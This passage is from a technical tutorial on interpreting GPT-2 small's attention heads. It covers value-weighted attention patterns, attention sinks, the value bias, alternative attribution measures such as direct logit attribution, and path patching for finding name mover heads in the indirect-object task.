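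The plotting function comes from CircuitsVis, a library for interactive attention diagrams. The demos use it for plain attention patterns, but it accepts any table with a row for each destination and a column for each source. Weighted entries can exceed 1, so the code divides them all by the largest entry, which preserves the ratios between them. AMICI, a package for biological data, has a built-in "value-weighted" option, with code adapted from Callum McDougall's fork of CircuitsVis.

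The *Exploratory Analysis Demo* loads GPT-2 small with the library's refactor_factored_attn_matrices option switched on. This option replaces each head's W_V and W_O with two other matrices that have the same product, so the model's output stays the same but the value vectors change length. Value-weighted patterns computed with the option are therefore not comparable to those computed without it.

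### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a name mover head at END divides its attention among four sources: the first token, IO, S1 and S2. The weights and norms in this table are invented.

| Source | Attention weight | Norm of value vector | Weighted entry | Share of row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 11.3% |
| IO ("Mary") | 0.30 | 6 | 1.80 | 67.7% |
| S1 ("John") | 0.06 | 6 | 0.36 | 13.5% |
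| S2 ("John") | 0.04 | 5 | 0.20 | 7.5% |

In the value-weighted pattern, the largest entry is at IO and is six times the entry for the first token, although the first token has twice IO's weight in the plain pattern. The entry for S1 is also larger than the first token's, even though S1 has only a tenth of the first token's weight. Someone who looked only at the plain pattern might mistakenly conclude that the head mostly reads the start of the text.

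The last column rescales the row to sum to 100%, which makes it easy to see where most of the input to END comes from and to compare the result with the plain weights. However, rescaling discards the total, which is 2.66 here.

Suppose that at another destination the same head gives 0.97 of its attention to the first token and 0.03 to IO. The entries are 0.485 and 0.18, and they sum to 0.665. After rescaling, IO accounts for 27% of this row, compared with 68% of the row for END. The shares differ by a factor of 2.5, but the vector that the head moves from IO to END is ten times as long as the one it moves from IO to this destination. A plot of rescaled rows can therefore make a head that moves very little to a destination look almost as active as one that is moving a name there.

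### Why heads attend to the first token

A head's attention weights always sum to one, so some tokens receive weight even when none matches its query. According to Elhage and colleagues, heads sometimes use certain tokens as a default position in this case. The value vectors at these positions are small, so attending to them has little effect. When the current token had not occurred before, induction heads in their two-layer model attended to the start token and did nothing.

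The blog post *Attention sink* looks for the same behaviour in GPT-2. It identifies induction heads using a sequence of 25 random tokens followed by the same 25 repeated, then runs the model on 128 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of texts. On that text, all of the identified heads gave an overwhelming share of their attention to the first token. The post shows attention patterns for only one text and doesn't measure value vectors, but its result agrees with what Elhage and colleagues saw in the smaller model.

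An attention sink is a position that attracts a large share of attention regardless of its content. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured how common this is in GPT-2 small using 300 texts of 40 tokens each, drawn equally from film reviews, mathematics problems and computer code. Tokens in the second half of each text gave the first position an average weight of 0.563 across all heads in layers 3 to 10, counted from zero. They excluded the first half because early positions have few other tokens to attend to.

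The researchers then changed parts of the model and measured the same average again.

| Change to the model | Mean weight on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Give position 1 the position embedding of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Set three chosen columns of the key matrices to zero | 0.367 |
| Set three random columns of the key matrices to zero | 0.563 |

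The sink depends on the position and hardly at all on which token is there, so a bright first column in the plain pattern for "When Mary and John went to the store" is not evidence that a head attends to "When" because of the word itself. If a text begins with a name, the plain pattern can't separate attention to the name from attention to the position. A start token avoids this problem because it occupies the first position.

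Ran-Milo and colleagues trace the effect to the query bias b_Q, a learned vector that a head adds to every query. In the dot product of query and key, the bias contributes b_Q · W_K x_j to the score. This term depends on the source j but not on the destination, so it shifts a source's score by the same amount for every destination. In most heads of the deeper layers, this term is far larger for position 1 than for any other position.

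This happens because the layer 0 MLP turns the position embedding of position 1 into a vector with extremely large values in three of its 768 coordinates. The key matrices of later heads give large weights to these three coordinates, in a direction that matches the query bias. The "chosen columns" in the table above are the ones that multiply these coordinates.

This circuit is specific to models like GPT-2. Sinks also develop in many newer models that have no query bias, and in models without MLPs or without position embeddings. Ran-Milo and colleagues explain how GPT-2 produces a sink, but not why training favours one. *One Token Is Enough* suggests that a sink lets a head avoid mixing information unnecessarily, because attending to a token with a very small value vector barely changes the residual stream.

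### How small the value vectors are

The value-weighted pattern removes the sink only if the sink's value vector is small. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) reports this for a head in the first layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The start token's value vector was much smaller than those of words with a meaning of their own, and delimiters, the tokens that separate parts of a text, fell in between. The paper calls the start token's small value vector a value-state drain.

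Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, extended the measurement to five models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families. For each head, they divided the norm of the value vector at the first token by the typical norm at other tokens. Each model's median ratio was between 0.05 and 0.30. The ratio in the invented example, 0.5 / 6 or about 0.08, is within this range. The range may not hold for GPT-2, which was not one of the five models, but step 3 of the code provides the norms needed to check a GPT-2 head.

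A small value vector can still produce the largest entry in a row. Suppose the first token has an attention weight of 0.9 and a value norm of 0.3, and all other tokens have a value norm of 1. The first token's entry is 0.27. The others share the remaining weight of 0.1, so none of their entries can exceed 0.1.

This seems to be common. Mudarisov and colleagues multiplied each value vector by its attention weight, then classified heads by which source most often contributed the largest resulting vector. In one of their three classes, that source is the first token, and in some models this was the largest class. Heads where the source was most often the current token made up only 5.8% to 17.2% of the heads in each model.

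Mudarisov and colleagues found that the vector at the first token points slightly against the value vectors of other tokens, with a median cosine similarity of about −0.1 to −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. A resting head therefore isn't completely inactive, because it adds a small vector that points this way.

Some sinks have large value vectors. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the amount of attention that tokens attract to predict when a model will state something false. Its results suggest that the useful signals come mainly from sinks with large value vectors. Such a sink can dominate a head's output at many destinations. It looks the same as a sink with a small value vector in a plain pattern, but its column stays bright in the value-weighted pattern.

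Sinks can also form at positions other than the first. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes tokens in DeepSeek-14B that behave normally up to layer 22. After that, their value norms fall below those of average tokens and closely track those of the start token. The paper reports that these late sinks are absent or very weak in small base models, so they are less of a concern in GPT-2 small.

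In the same model, the sinks have shorter value vectors than average, but their residual vectors are orders of magnitude longer. GPT-2 also has very long residual vectors at the first position. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that in GPT-2 Medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small, the norm of these vectors grows from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3.

A long residual vector can produce a short value vector because the model normalizes the residual vector before it enters a head. If a few coordinates are enormous, they account for nearly all of the normalized vector's length, and the other coordinates shrink towards zero. If W_V also gives the large coordinates little weight, the value vector is short. Residual norms therefore can't replace value norms in this calculation.

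Value weighting can also reveal sources that are easy to miss in the plain pattern. Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, found many value vectors that received very little attention but were long enough to dominate the weighted sum. For example, a source with a weight of 0.06 and a value norm of 40 would have an entry of 2.4, larger than IO's entry in the invented example. They concluded that interpreting attention weights directly is misleading unless all value vectors have the same length.

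Bricken and Pehlevan also trained a GPT-2 model that normalizes every value vector, and its performance did not change. In such a model, the plain and value-weighted patterns are the same up to a constant factor. The released GPT-2 models don't normalize value vectors, so the analysis has to apply the weighting.

### The value bias

GPT-2's value vectors include a learned bias, b_V, which adds the same constant to the weighted sum whatever the attention weights are:

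Σ_j A_ij (W_V x_j + b_V) = Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j + b_V

If the norms include b_V, the value-weighted pattern spreads this constant over the sources in proportion to their attention weights. A source that contributes almost nothing of its own can then have a large entry just because the head attends to it, which is the problem value weighting is supposed to solve.

To see how much this can matter in the invented example, suppose for simplicity that value vectors have two components and that, without the bias, they are (0.3, 0.4) at the first token and (6, 0) at IO. Their lengths are 0.5 and 6, as before. Adding a bias of (3, 4) changes the vectors to (3.3, 4.4) and (9, 4), with lengths of 5.5 and 9.85. The entries are now 0.60 × 5.5 = 3.30 for the first token and 0.30 × 9.85 = 2.95 for IO. The first token again has the largest entry, although attending to it instead of to another source makes no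 more difference than before.

For this reason, the code subtracts b_V before computing the norms. The library's *further comments* on its loading options also describe this bias as a constant that belongs to the whole attention layer. If the library has already moved the bias to the layer, b_V is zero and the subtraction has no effect.

The normalization before each attention layer adds another learned constant, which W_V turns into a fixed part of every value vector. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* documents a function that folds the normalization's weights and biases into the attention layer. After folding, b_V contains both constants, so subtracting it removes both.

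Leaving out the bias changes what a zero entry means. If W_V x_j at the first token is nearly equal to −b_V, a head that gives its full weight to this token writes almost nothing, because the two terms cancel. Without the bias, however, the token's value vector is about as long as b_V, so its column is bright. When the first column stays bright after weighting, computing the norms with the bias as well shows whether the terms cancel.

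The argument also depends on the weights summing to 1. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, released in 2025, give each head an extra entry in the softmax that belongs to no token. Any weight on that entry leaves less than 1 for the actual tokens. If the extra entry gets 0.6, only 0.4 of the value bias reaches the weighted sum. The bias's contribution in these models therefore depends on the attention pattern, though it still carries no information about any particular token.

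### Reading rows, columns and diagonals

Each row shows where one destination position gets its input. For a name mover head in the Mary and John sentence, the relevant row is END, and its largest entry should be in the "Mary" column. Rows near the top are less informative because the first position can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1, and the next few can attend to only a few positions.

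A column shows which destinations read from one source. Value weighting multiplies the whole column by the same number, so it never changes which destination reads most from that source. It can only change comparisons between entries in different columns, including entries in the same row. If a column is bright in the plain pattern and dark after weighting, the head is probably using that source as a resting position.

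Ranking sources by their column sums favors early tokens even if the head treats all sources alike, because only positions at or after a source can attend to it. In the 15-token table, the start token has 15 possible destinations and the final "to" has one.

A diagonal shows attention at a fixed distance. The main diagonal shows each position's attention to itself, and the one just below it shows attention to the previous token. The TransformerLens demo looks for induction heads using 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. A head that attends to the earlier copy of the current token produces a line 50 positions back. An induction head attends to the token after that copy, so its line is 49 positions back.

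An induction score should average the weights N − 1 positions back, where N is the length of the random sequence. The code in the *Attention sink* post does this, but the post's formula averages the weights N positions back, which would measure duplicate token heads.

The Mary and John sentence is too short for this test because it gives an induction head only one relevant entry, in row 10, column 5, where the second "John" attends to "went", and one entry doesn't form a line. On longer texts, the entries along a diagonal come from sources with different value norms, so a weighted line can look uneven even when the attention is steady. The plain weights are better for measuring how consistently a head selects a position, and the weighted ones are better for measuring how much it moves from there.

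Each column label names a token, but the head reads the residual vector at that position. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo* gives the example of a full stop, whose vector may hold a summary of the sentence before it. A head that attends to the full stop may be moving only that summary, and the entry would look just as bright if the head were moving information about the full stop itself. Colours are also hard to compare between heads, because each head has its own W_O, which may lengthen or shorten the vectors the head moves.

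Elhage and colleagues caution that patterns on a single text are weak evidence of how a head behaves in general. They first showed value-weighted patterns for the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, then tested their reading on random tokens repeated three times. For IOI prompts, one can average the weighted tables over many sentences from the same template, because the names are always in the same positions. Each attention weight has to be multiplied by the value vector's norm before averaging. If a head attends strongly to a source token only in sentences where that token's value vector is short, multiplying the average weight by the average norm makes the entry too large.

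## What value weighting leaves out, and other ways to weight attention

A value-weighted pattern shows the length of the vector that a head takes from each source. It doesn't show the vector's direction, what W_O does to it, whether it affects the prediction, or which token its contents came from. Other measures provide some of this information, but each has its own limitations.

### The split between W_V and W_O

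Multiplying W_V by any invertible 64 × 64 matrix and W_O by the inverse leaves the product W_O W_V the same. The head then writes the same vectors as before, but its value vectors change.

Suppose a head gives equal attention to two sources with value vectors (3, 0) and (0, 1), and W_O leaves vectors unchanged. The first source's value-weighted entry is three times the second's. Now let W_V also divide the first component by 3 and multiply the second by 6, and let W_O reverse both steps. The value vectors become (1, 0) and (0, 6), so the second source's entry is six times the first's, even though the head's output is the same as before.

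The simplest fix is to take the norm after W_O, as Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) do in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. Their measure is

A_ij ‖W_O v_j‖

which depends only on the product of the two matrices. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the entries are 1.90, 0.60 and 0.14, compared with 2.16, 0.85 and 0.10 before W_O. Because all heads write to the same residual stream, the new entries are also comparable between heads.

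Kobayashi and colleagues' formula includes the value bias. In GPT-2, the reasons for subtracting b_V before computing the norms apply here too.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested the measure on BERT-base, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT-base is a Google model with 12 layers of 12 heads that fills in masked words using the text on both sides. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads attend heavily to punctuation and to the separator tokens that mark the end of a passage. The new measure showed that these tokens add little to the heads' outputs, because the tokens' vectors are short.

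For separators, the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69, so the two tend to offset each other. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Rarer words had longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75, whereas attention weights were almost unrelated to word frequency.

The researchers also trained a model to translate German into English and used its attention to match each English word with a German one. They compared the matches with human annotations over five training runs. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with plain weights and 25.0% with norms. An older program designed for the task, fast_align, had an error rate of 28.4%.

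These figures are for matching German words to the English word the model has just read. When German words were matched instead to the English word the model is about to produce, the best layer's error rate fell from 47.7% to 41.4%. However, the layer with the largest average norm had an error rate of 83.0% in this setting, so a large norm is not a reliable sign that a layer does what a researcher is looking for.

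Norm weighting doesn't improve every application. Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, trained a classifier to find unsupported statements in generated text, using attention patterns from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When they weighted attention by the norm after W_O, the classifier's F1 score rose from 42.7 to 44.5 on summaries, fell from 56.3 to 55.6 on question answering, and barely changed on texts generated from data. These results are only indirect evidence about the two measures, because a classifier can use any pattern that correlates with errors, whether or not it describes what the heads move.

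Some researchers still take the norm before W_O. For example, *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) scores each head by the average length of its output before W_O is applied. These scores are hard to compare between heads because rescaling a head's W_V and W_O can change its score without changing what it does. The paper also measures the effect of setting a head's output to zero, which such rescaling does not change.

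### Vectors that cancel

Lengths are never negative, so no measure based on them alone can show that two vectors cancel. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two sources, whose vectors after W_O are (3, 0) and (−3, 0). Each source has an entry of 1.5, but the head writes (0, 0).

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure how far each source's vector points in the same direction as the output. If o_i is the head's output at destination i, the contribution weight of source j is

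c_ij = (o_i · A_ij W_O v_j) / ‖o_i‖²

This is equal to the product of three factors:

c_ij = A_ij × (‖W_O v_j‖ / ‖o_i‖) × cos(o_i, W_O v_j)

The cosine is 1 if the source's vector points the same way as the output, 0 if the two are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The contribution weights for a destination sum to 1, because the vectors A_ij W_O v_j sum to o_i and o_i · o_i = ‖o_i‖².

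If the attention weights in the example are 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the head writes (0.6, 0) and the contribution weights are 3 and −2. The negative weight correctly shows that the second source opposes the output, but the weights no longer look like shares of a whole. With equal attention, the output is zero and the contribution weights are undefined. Contribution weights are therefore hardest to interpret when the vectors nearly cancel.

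Another option is to compare each source's vector with the combined output of all heads in the layer. Cunningham and Muça Cirone used this comparison, ignoring its sign, to rank tokens in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They set the vectors of the highest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. If the ranking is good, removing these tokens should do the most damage. In a second test, they removed the lowest-ranked tokens to check whether this did the least damage.

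On mathematics problems, contribution weights did best in both tests, norms after W_O came next, and plain attention did worst. The results on educational web pages were similar, with a partial exception for DeepSeek-7B. The researchers protected attention sinks from removal in these tests, so the ranking applies mainly to other tokens.

The researchers also measured how much of the variation in contribution weights these factors explain in Llama-3.1-8B. For tokens after the first, attention alone explained 45%, attention times length 58%, and attention times the cosine 83%. With the first token included, length mattered more than direction: attention times length explained 49%, and attention times the cosine 31%. A measure based only on lengths therefore misses much of what determines the contribution weights of tokens after the first. These figures don't test whether contribution weights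 are a good measure, since the three factors define them.

A short value vector can also matter. As Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the value vector of the first token, an attention sink, Llama-3.1-8B's predictions became steadily worse. That token's column would be dark in a value-weighted pattern, even though the model depends on its value vector. None of these experiments used GPT-2.

### Vectors that do not affect the answer

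A contribution weight measures a source's share of the head's output, not its effect on the model's prediction. Suppose a head writes (10, 0) from one source and (0, 1) from another. The second source has a contribution weight of 1/101, or about 1%. But if the choice between "Mary" and "John" depends only on the second component, that source accounts for all of the head's effect on the choice.

Direct logit attribution measures this effect by projecting what a component writes onto the unembedding vectors. For the choice between two names, one takes the earlier formula for a head's direct contribution to a logit and replaces the unembedding vector of a single token with u_IO − u_S, the difference between the vectors of the two names. The head's direct contribution to the logit difference is then

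(1/s) o_i · (u_IO − u_S)

where s is again the factor from the final normalization. Source j's part of this is

(1/s) A_ij (W_O v_j) · (u_IO − u_S)

A positive number favours "Mary" and a negative one favours "John". Adding up the numbers for all the sources gives the head's contribution, apart from any bias. Both formulas assume that the residual stream is centred and that the unembedding vectors include the normalization's learned scale.

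Suppose that u_IO − u_S is (1, −3) in the two-dimensional example, and leave out the factor 1/s. The measures then compare as follows.

| Source | Attention weight | Value-weighted entry | Norm after W_O | Contribution weight | Effect on logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.16 | 1.90 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.05 | −0.2 |

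Source 1 has the largest entry in every column except the last. Its vector, (3, 1), is at right angles to (1, −3), so it has no direct effect on the choice between the names.

The following lines continue the earlier code for head 9.9. By default, TransformerLens handles the centring and the learned scale when it loads the model.

```
mary = model.to_single_token(" Mary")
john = model.to_single_token(" John")

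d = model.W_U[:, mary] - model.W_U[:, john]   # 768 numbers
w = model.W_O[9, 9] @ d                       # 64 numbers
s = cache["ln_final.hook_scale"][0, -1]       # factor at END

effect = A[-1] * (V @ w) / s                  # one number per source
```

The code projects the direction d back through W_O once, so each source needs only a 64-dimensional dot product. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) gives pseudocode that uses the same shortcut and sums the results over all heads and layers to compare how much two groups of tokens influence the next word.

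### The approximation for the final layer norm

Both formulas hold s fixed, and many researchers leave it out. Wang and colleagues did so for GPT-2 small and reported that more complicated approximations gave similar results. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also ignores layer normalization when it divides a logit among heads and source positions.

Leaving out s doesn't affect comparisons between sources at the same destination, because they are all divided by the same s. It can affect comparisons between prompts, where s may differ.

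Even with the correct s, a head's direct contribution can differ from the effect of removing the head. Suppose the final vector is (3, 4), its first component determines the logit difference, and normalization divides the vector by its length, 5. The logit difference is then 0.6. A head that wrote (0, 4) has a direct contribution of zero, but removing it would leave (3, 0), which normalizes to (1, 0), and the logit difference would rise to 1. The head lowers the difference only by making the vector longer, an effect that direct logit attribution does not measure.

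### What attribution adds to the attention pattern

For the name movers, the attention weight is already a good guide to the direct effect. Wang and colleagues compared each head's attention to a name with how strongly its output pointed in the direction of that name's logit, and found a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to the indirect object, as name movers do, but they lower its logit. Plain and value-weighted attention patterns cannot distinguish them from name movers because neither pattern shows the sign of a head's effect on the logit. Direct logit attribution does show the sign, and it gives these two heads negative values.

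Splitting the attribution by source can also separate two effects of one head. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how Pythia-2.8B completes prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". For some heads, nearly all the effect on the answer came from the subject, "The Colosseum", and for others it came from the relation, "is in the country of". A third group used both, with neither part contributing more than ten times as much as the other. These mixed heads extracted the correct country from the subject and also used the relation to raise the logits of many countries at once. Attribution for the whole head would have combined the two effects into one number.

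In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) tested whether attribution finds important heads better than attention does. They hid a fact in a long text and asked questions whose answer was not simply a copy of the relevant words. For example, a model might have to attend to "Eiffel Tower" and answer "Yuki", the name of a person the text connects with it. They scored each head by how much its output from the relevant passage raised the answer's logit, minus its contribution from the rest of the text, adjusted for length.

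They then disabled the highest-scoring heads by replacing their queries with averages. With 50 heads disabled, Qwen3-8B's score for overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.401 to zero. When they chose the heads by the same procedure but with attention weights instead of logit contributions, the score fell only to 0.148.

Choosing heads by logit contribution also worked better than choosing them by attention in Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-12B, and the two methods were about equal in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. Attention did better in Gemma-3-27B, where disabling 20 heads gave an overlap score of 0.118 for heads chosen by attention and 0.369 for heads chosen by logit contribution. Logit contribution was therefore the more reliable method across these models.

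Disabling heads that raise the answer's logit does not necessarily hurt performance, because it matters where their contributions come from. As a check, Gema and colleagues disabled heads that made equally large contributions from outside the relevant passage, and performance stayed close to normal.

Direct logit attribution leaves out effects through later heads, so S-inhibition heads can have small direct contributions even though the model needs them.

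### Information that came from other tokens

All of these measures assign a contribution to the position the head reads from. If an earlier head moved information there from another token, the later head's pattern doesn't show where that information came from.

Suppose an early head at position 3 gives position 2 a weight of 0.8, and a later head at position 5 gives position 3 a weight of 0.5. The later head's pattern shows only that it reads from position 3. But together the two heads can carry information from position 2 to position 5, with a combined weight of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

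Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. When attention patterns are frozen, the virtual head's pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, not counting longer chains. Virtual heads had only a small effect on performance in their two-layer model, but Elhage and colleagues suspected that virtual heads matter more in larger models.

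One can also estimate how much of each source vector came from each input token. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives an example in which the vectors at two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" accounts for half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so it contributes 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 in total. The result is only as accurate as the estimated fractions, which are harder to estimate when information passes through MLPs, since an MLP's output isn't a sum of separate contributions from its inputs.

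Chughtai and colleagues found evidence of this mixing in prompts about facts. Heads attending to the relation often favoured the correct answer over other plausible ones, apparently because information about the subject had already moved there. They consider attribution by source reasonable for short prompts, but warn that it may mislead in longer texts, where models can store information at intermediate tokens.

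In the Mary and John sentence, the problem is small for the name movers. The mask lets position 2 receive information only from "When" and "Mary" itself, plus the start token if there is one, so the vector there can't contain anything about John. The problem is much larger for the S-inhibition heads, because the pointer they read at the second "John" comes from earlier heads.

### Whether attention explains a prediction

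These limits are part of an older dispute about whether attention weights explain a model's output. In 2019, Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*, and Wiegreffe and Pinter responded with *Attention is not not Explanation*. Critics of attention-based explanations object to treating a token's attention weight as a measure of its importance.

Kobayashi and colleagues argue partly that attention weights leave out the vectors that the head combines. They cite a finding by Clark and colleagues that BERT gives separators very large weights, although changing those weights hardly affects its predictions. Different weights can also produce the same output. If the value vectors at both mentions of "John" were identical, a head would write the same vector whether it gave them weights of 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9. Someone looking only at the weights might explain the two cases differently,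 even though the head behaves the same way in both.

Elhage and colleagues respond by describing when one can take a pattern at face value. In a model with only attention layers, they argue, this is possible when heads act in isolation. The pattern then shows which tokens a head reads, and the OV matrix shows how reading them changes the logits. It becomes misleading when heads interact, which can happen in three ways:

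- Q-composition: an earlier head changes a later head's queries.
- K-composition: an earlier head changes a later head's keys.
- V-composition: an earlier head changes what a later head moves.

The IOI task involves Q-composition in the name movers, K-composition in the induction heads and V-composition in the S-inhibition heads. Someone who saw only that head 4.11 attends to the previous token could not tell that this helps a later head find a repeated name.

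The two positions are largely compatible. The critics are right that an attention weight alone doesn't measure importance, and Elhage and colleagues use it as only one part of a calculation. Their argument also covers only models without MLPs. GPT-2 has MLPs, so even a head that no other head influences may depend on one. For a name mover in the Mary and John sentence, the pattern supports the claim that the head reads from "Mary", and the OV matrix shows that it copies the name, but the pattern doesn't explain why the head attends to "Mary" rather than "John".

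Gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, are not a definitive test either. Kobayashi and colleagues note that the gradient of a weighted sum with respect to one of its vectors is just the weight, so it also ignores the vector's length. Elhage and colleagues add that when an induction head attends to one token with near certainty, small changes to the keys barely affect its attention. The gradient may therefore be small for the token before it, even though the head used that token to locate the one it attends to. A disagreement between attention and gradients doesn't by itself show that the attention pattern is wrong.

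### The measures compared

In this table, A_ij is the attention weight, v_j the value vector, o_i the head's output, and s the factor in the final normalization.

| Measure | Formula | Sign | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | A_ij | Never negative | What the head moves from the source |
| Value-weighted attention | A_ij ‖v_j‖ | Never negative | The effect of W_O, and the vector's direction |
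| Norm after W_O | A_ij ‖W_O v_j‖ | Never negative | The vector's direction, and so any cancellation |
| Contribution weight | (o_i · A_ij W_O v_j) / ‖o_i‖² | Positive or negative | Whether the head's output affects the prediction |
| Direct logit attribution, per head | (1/s) o_i · (u_IO − u_S) | Positive or negative | Which source the effect comes from, and effects through later layers |
| Direct logit attribution, per source | (1/s) A_ij (W_O v_j) · (u_IO − u_S) | Positive or negative | Effects through later layers, and where the information at the source came from |

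## How mover heads are found and tested in GPT-2 small

Attention patterns and logit attributions describe what happens in a run of the model. To test whether the answer depends on a particular head, a researcher has to change that head's output and run the model again. Wang and colleagues did this systematically in 2022, working back from the logits towards the input. They first looked for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on.

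### Knockouts and reference prompts

A knockout removes a head's contribution while the rest of the model keeps running. The simplest version sets the head's output to zero. Later layers may rely on the head's average output as if it were a constant bias, so zeroing it can disrupt computations unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way and instead replaced a head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts, which they call mean ablation.

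Averaging a head's output over the reference prompts keeps what the prompts share and removes what varies between them. Suppose a head writes (4, 1) when it reads "Mary", (4, −3) when it reads "John" and (4, 2) when it reads "Anna". The average is (4, 0), which keeps the first component, which might indicate that a name should come next, but removes the second, which depends on the name.

The reference prompts therefore determine what a knockout tests. Wang and colleagues used prompts with the same grammar as the IOI prompts but with three different random names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Laura gave a drink to". Neither "Alice" nor "Tom" is clearly the right answer. Ordinary IOI prompts would be a poor choice because they all repeat a name, so a duplicate token head's average output over them would still indicate that a name was repeated. The researchers averaged over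 each template separately because a position that holds a subject in one template may hold a verb in another.

A knockout measures a head's total effect, which can mislead. The effect may run through later heads, as it does for S-inhibition heads, or look too small because other heads make up for the loss.

### Path patching

Activation patching replaces a head's output with its output on a different prompt and recomputes everything that follows. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) explains that this does not show whether the head affects the logits directly or through a later component.

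Suppose head A contributes 2 to the logit difference on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one, and a later head B always contributes half as much as A. Patching A lowers the logit difference by 2 + 1 = 3. If B's contribution instead rises by three quarters of any drop in A's, the same patch lowers the logit difference by only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. A's direct contribution is 2 in both cases.

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to measure the direct contribution alone. For head 9.9, the original prompt is the sentence about Mary and John, and the altered prompt is the same sentence with three random names. The procedure takes four runs:

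1. Run the altered prompt and store the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt and store the output of every head.
3. Run the original prompt again, holding every head at its output from run 2, except that head 9.9 gets its output from run 1 at END. Recompute the MLPs and normalization steps, and store the final residual vector at END.
4. Run the original prompt once more, substitute the stored vector for the final residual vector at END, and measure the logit difference.

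Run 3 holds all later heads fixed, so the change cannot alter their outputs. The change in the logit difference from run 2 to run 4 is therefore the direct effect of head 9.9. Wang and colleagues averaged this effect over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

The "direct" effect here can include changes that pass through the MLPs after head 9.9, because run 3 blocks only the paths that go through other attention heads. Direct logit attribution leaves out those MLPs, so the two measures can give different results for the same head.

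Path patching also applies the final normalization to the changed vector, whereas logit attribution usually holds the scaling factor fixed or ignores it. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compares the two approaches on a task where the model must pick a year later than a given one. Path patching reproduced all the results from projecting outputs onto the unembedding vectors, so approximating the normalization seems to have caused little error on that task.

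A path can end at the final residual vector or at the queries, keys or values of a later head. If it ends at a later head's input, run 4 recomputes everything after that point, and the result shows how much the earlier head matters through that input.

As with knockouts, the choice of prompts limits what the method can detect. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) gives an example from GPT-2 with a prompt that contains a number. Corrupting the input to heads 5.6 and 6.1 made the model less likely to continue with a number. Patching in a different number had no effect through these heads, so they seem to respond to the presence of a number and not to its value. Similarly, the three-name prompts cannot reveal a head that only signals that a name should come next, because a name should come next in both versions of the sentence.

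### Finding the name movers

Wang and colleagues patched the direct path from each head to the logits and found that only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, so these heads help the model choose the right name, while 10.7 and 11.10 hinder it, since patching either one raised the difference.

This result shows that the heads matter but not what they do. The three helpful heads attend from END to the indirect object with an average weight of 0.59, which suggested that they might copy whichever name they attend to.

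To test whether the heads copy the names they attend to, the researchers compared attention to each name with output in that name's direction and found a correlation above 0.81. They included both names, adding together the weights on the two mentions of the subject. Including the wrong name makes the test more informative because, if the heads copy, their output should point more strongly towards "John" whenever they attend more to "John", even though "John" is the wrong answer. High copy scores then confirmed that the heads' OV matrices copy names in general.

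A correlation of 0.81 between attention and output means that attention accounts for about 66% of the variation in output (0.81² ≈ 0.66). Some of the rest could come from the value vectors, because a longer value vector can produce more output for the same attention weight. A value-weighted pattern would help here because it takes that length into account.

The value-weighted pattern would also show whether the 0.41 of attention on other tokens moves much information from "John" or mostly goes to a first token with a short value vector.

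### What a search by attention alone gets wrong

Without path patching, a search for heads that attend strongly from END to the indirect object would include 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the correct name's logit. A search for heads that attend from END to any name would also include the four S-inhibition heads, which affect the answer mainly through other heads.

The search would also miss nine heads in the explanation by Wang and colleagues. These are previous token, duplicate token and induction heads, which act at earlier positions, so the row for END does not show what they do.

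Head 5.8 is hard to spot even in the attention row for the second "John", where it gives "went" a weight of less than 0.1. Only the start token gets more. Value weighting could help, since "went" would become the largest entry in the row if the start token had a short value vector.

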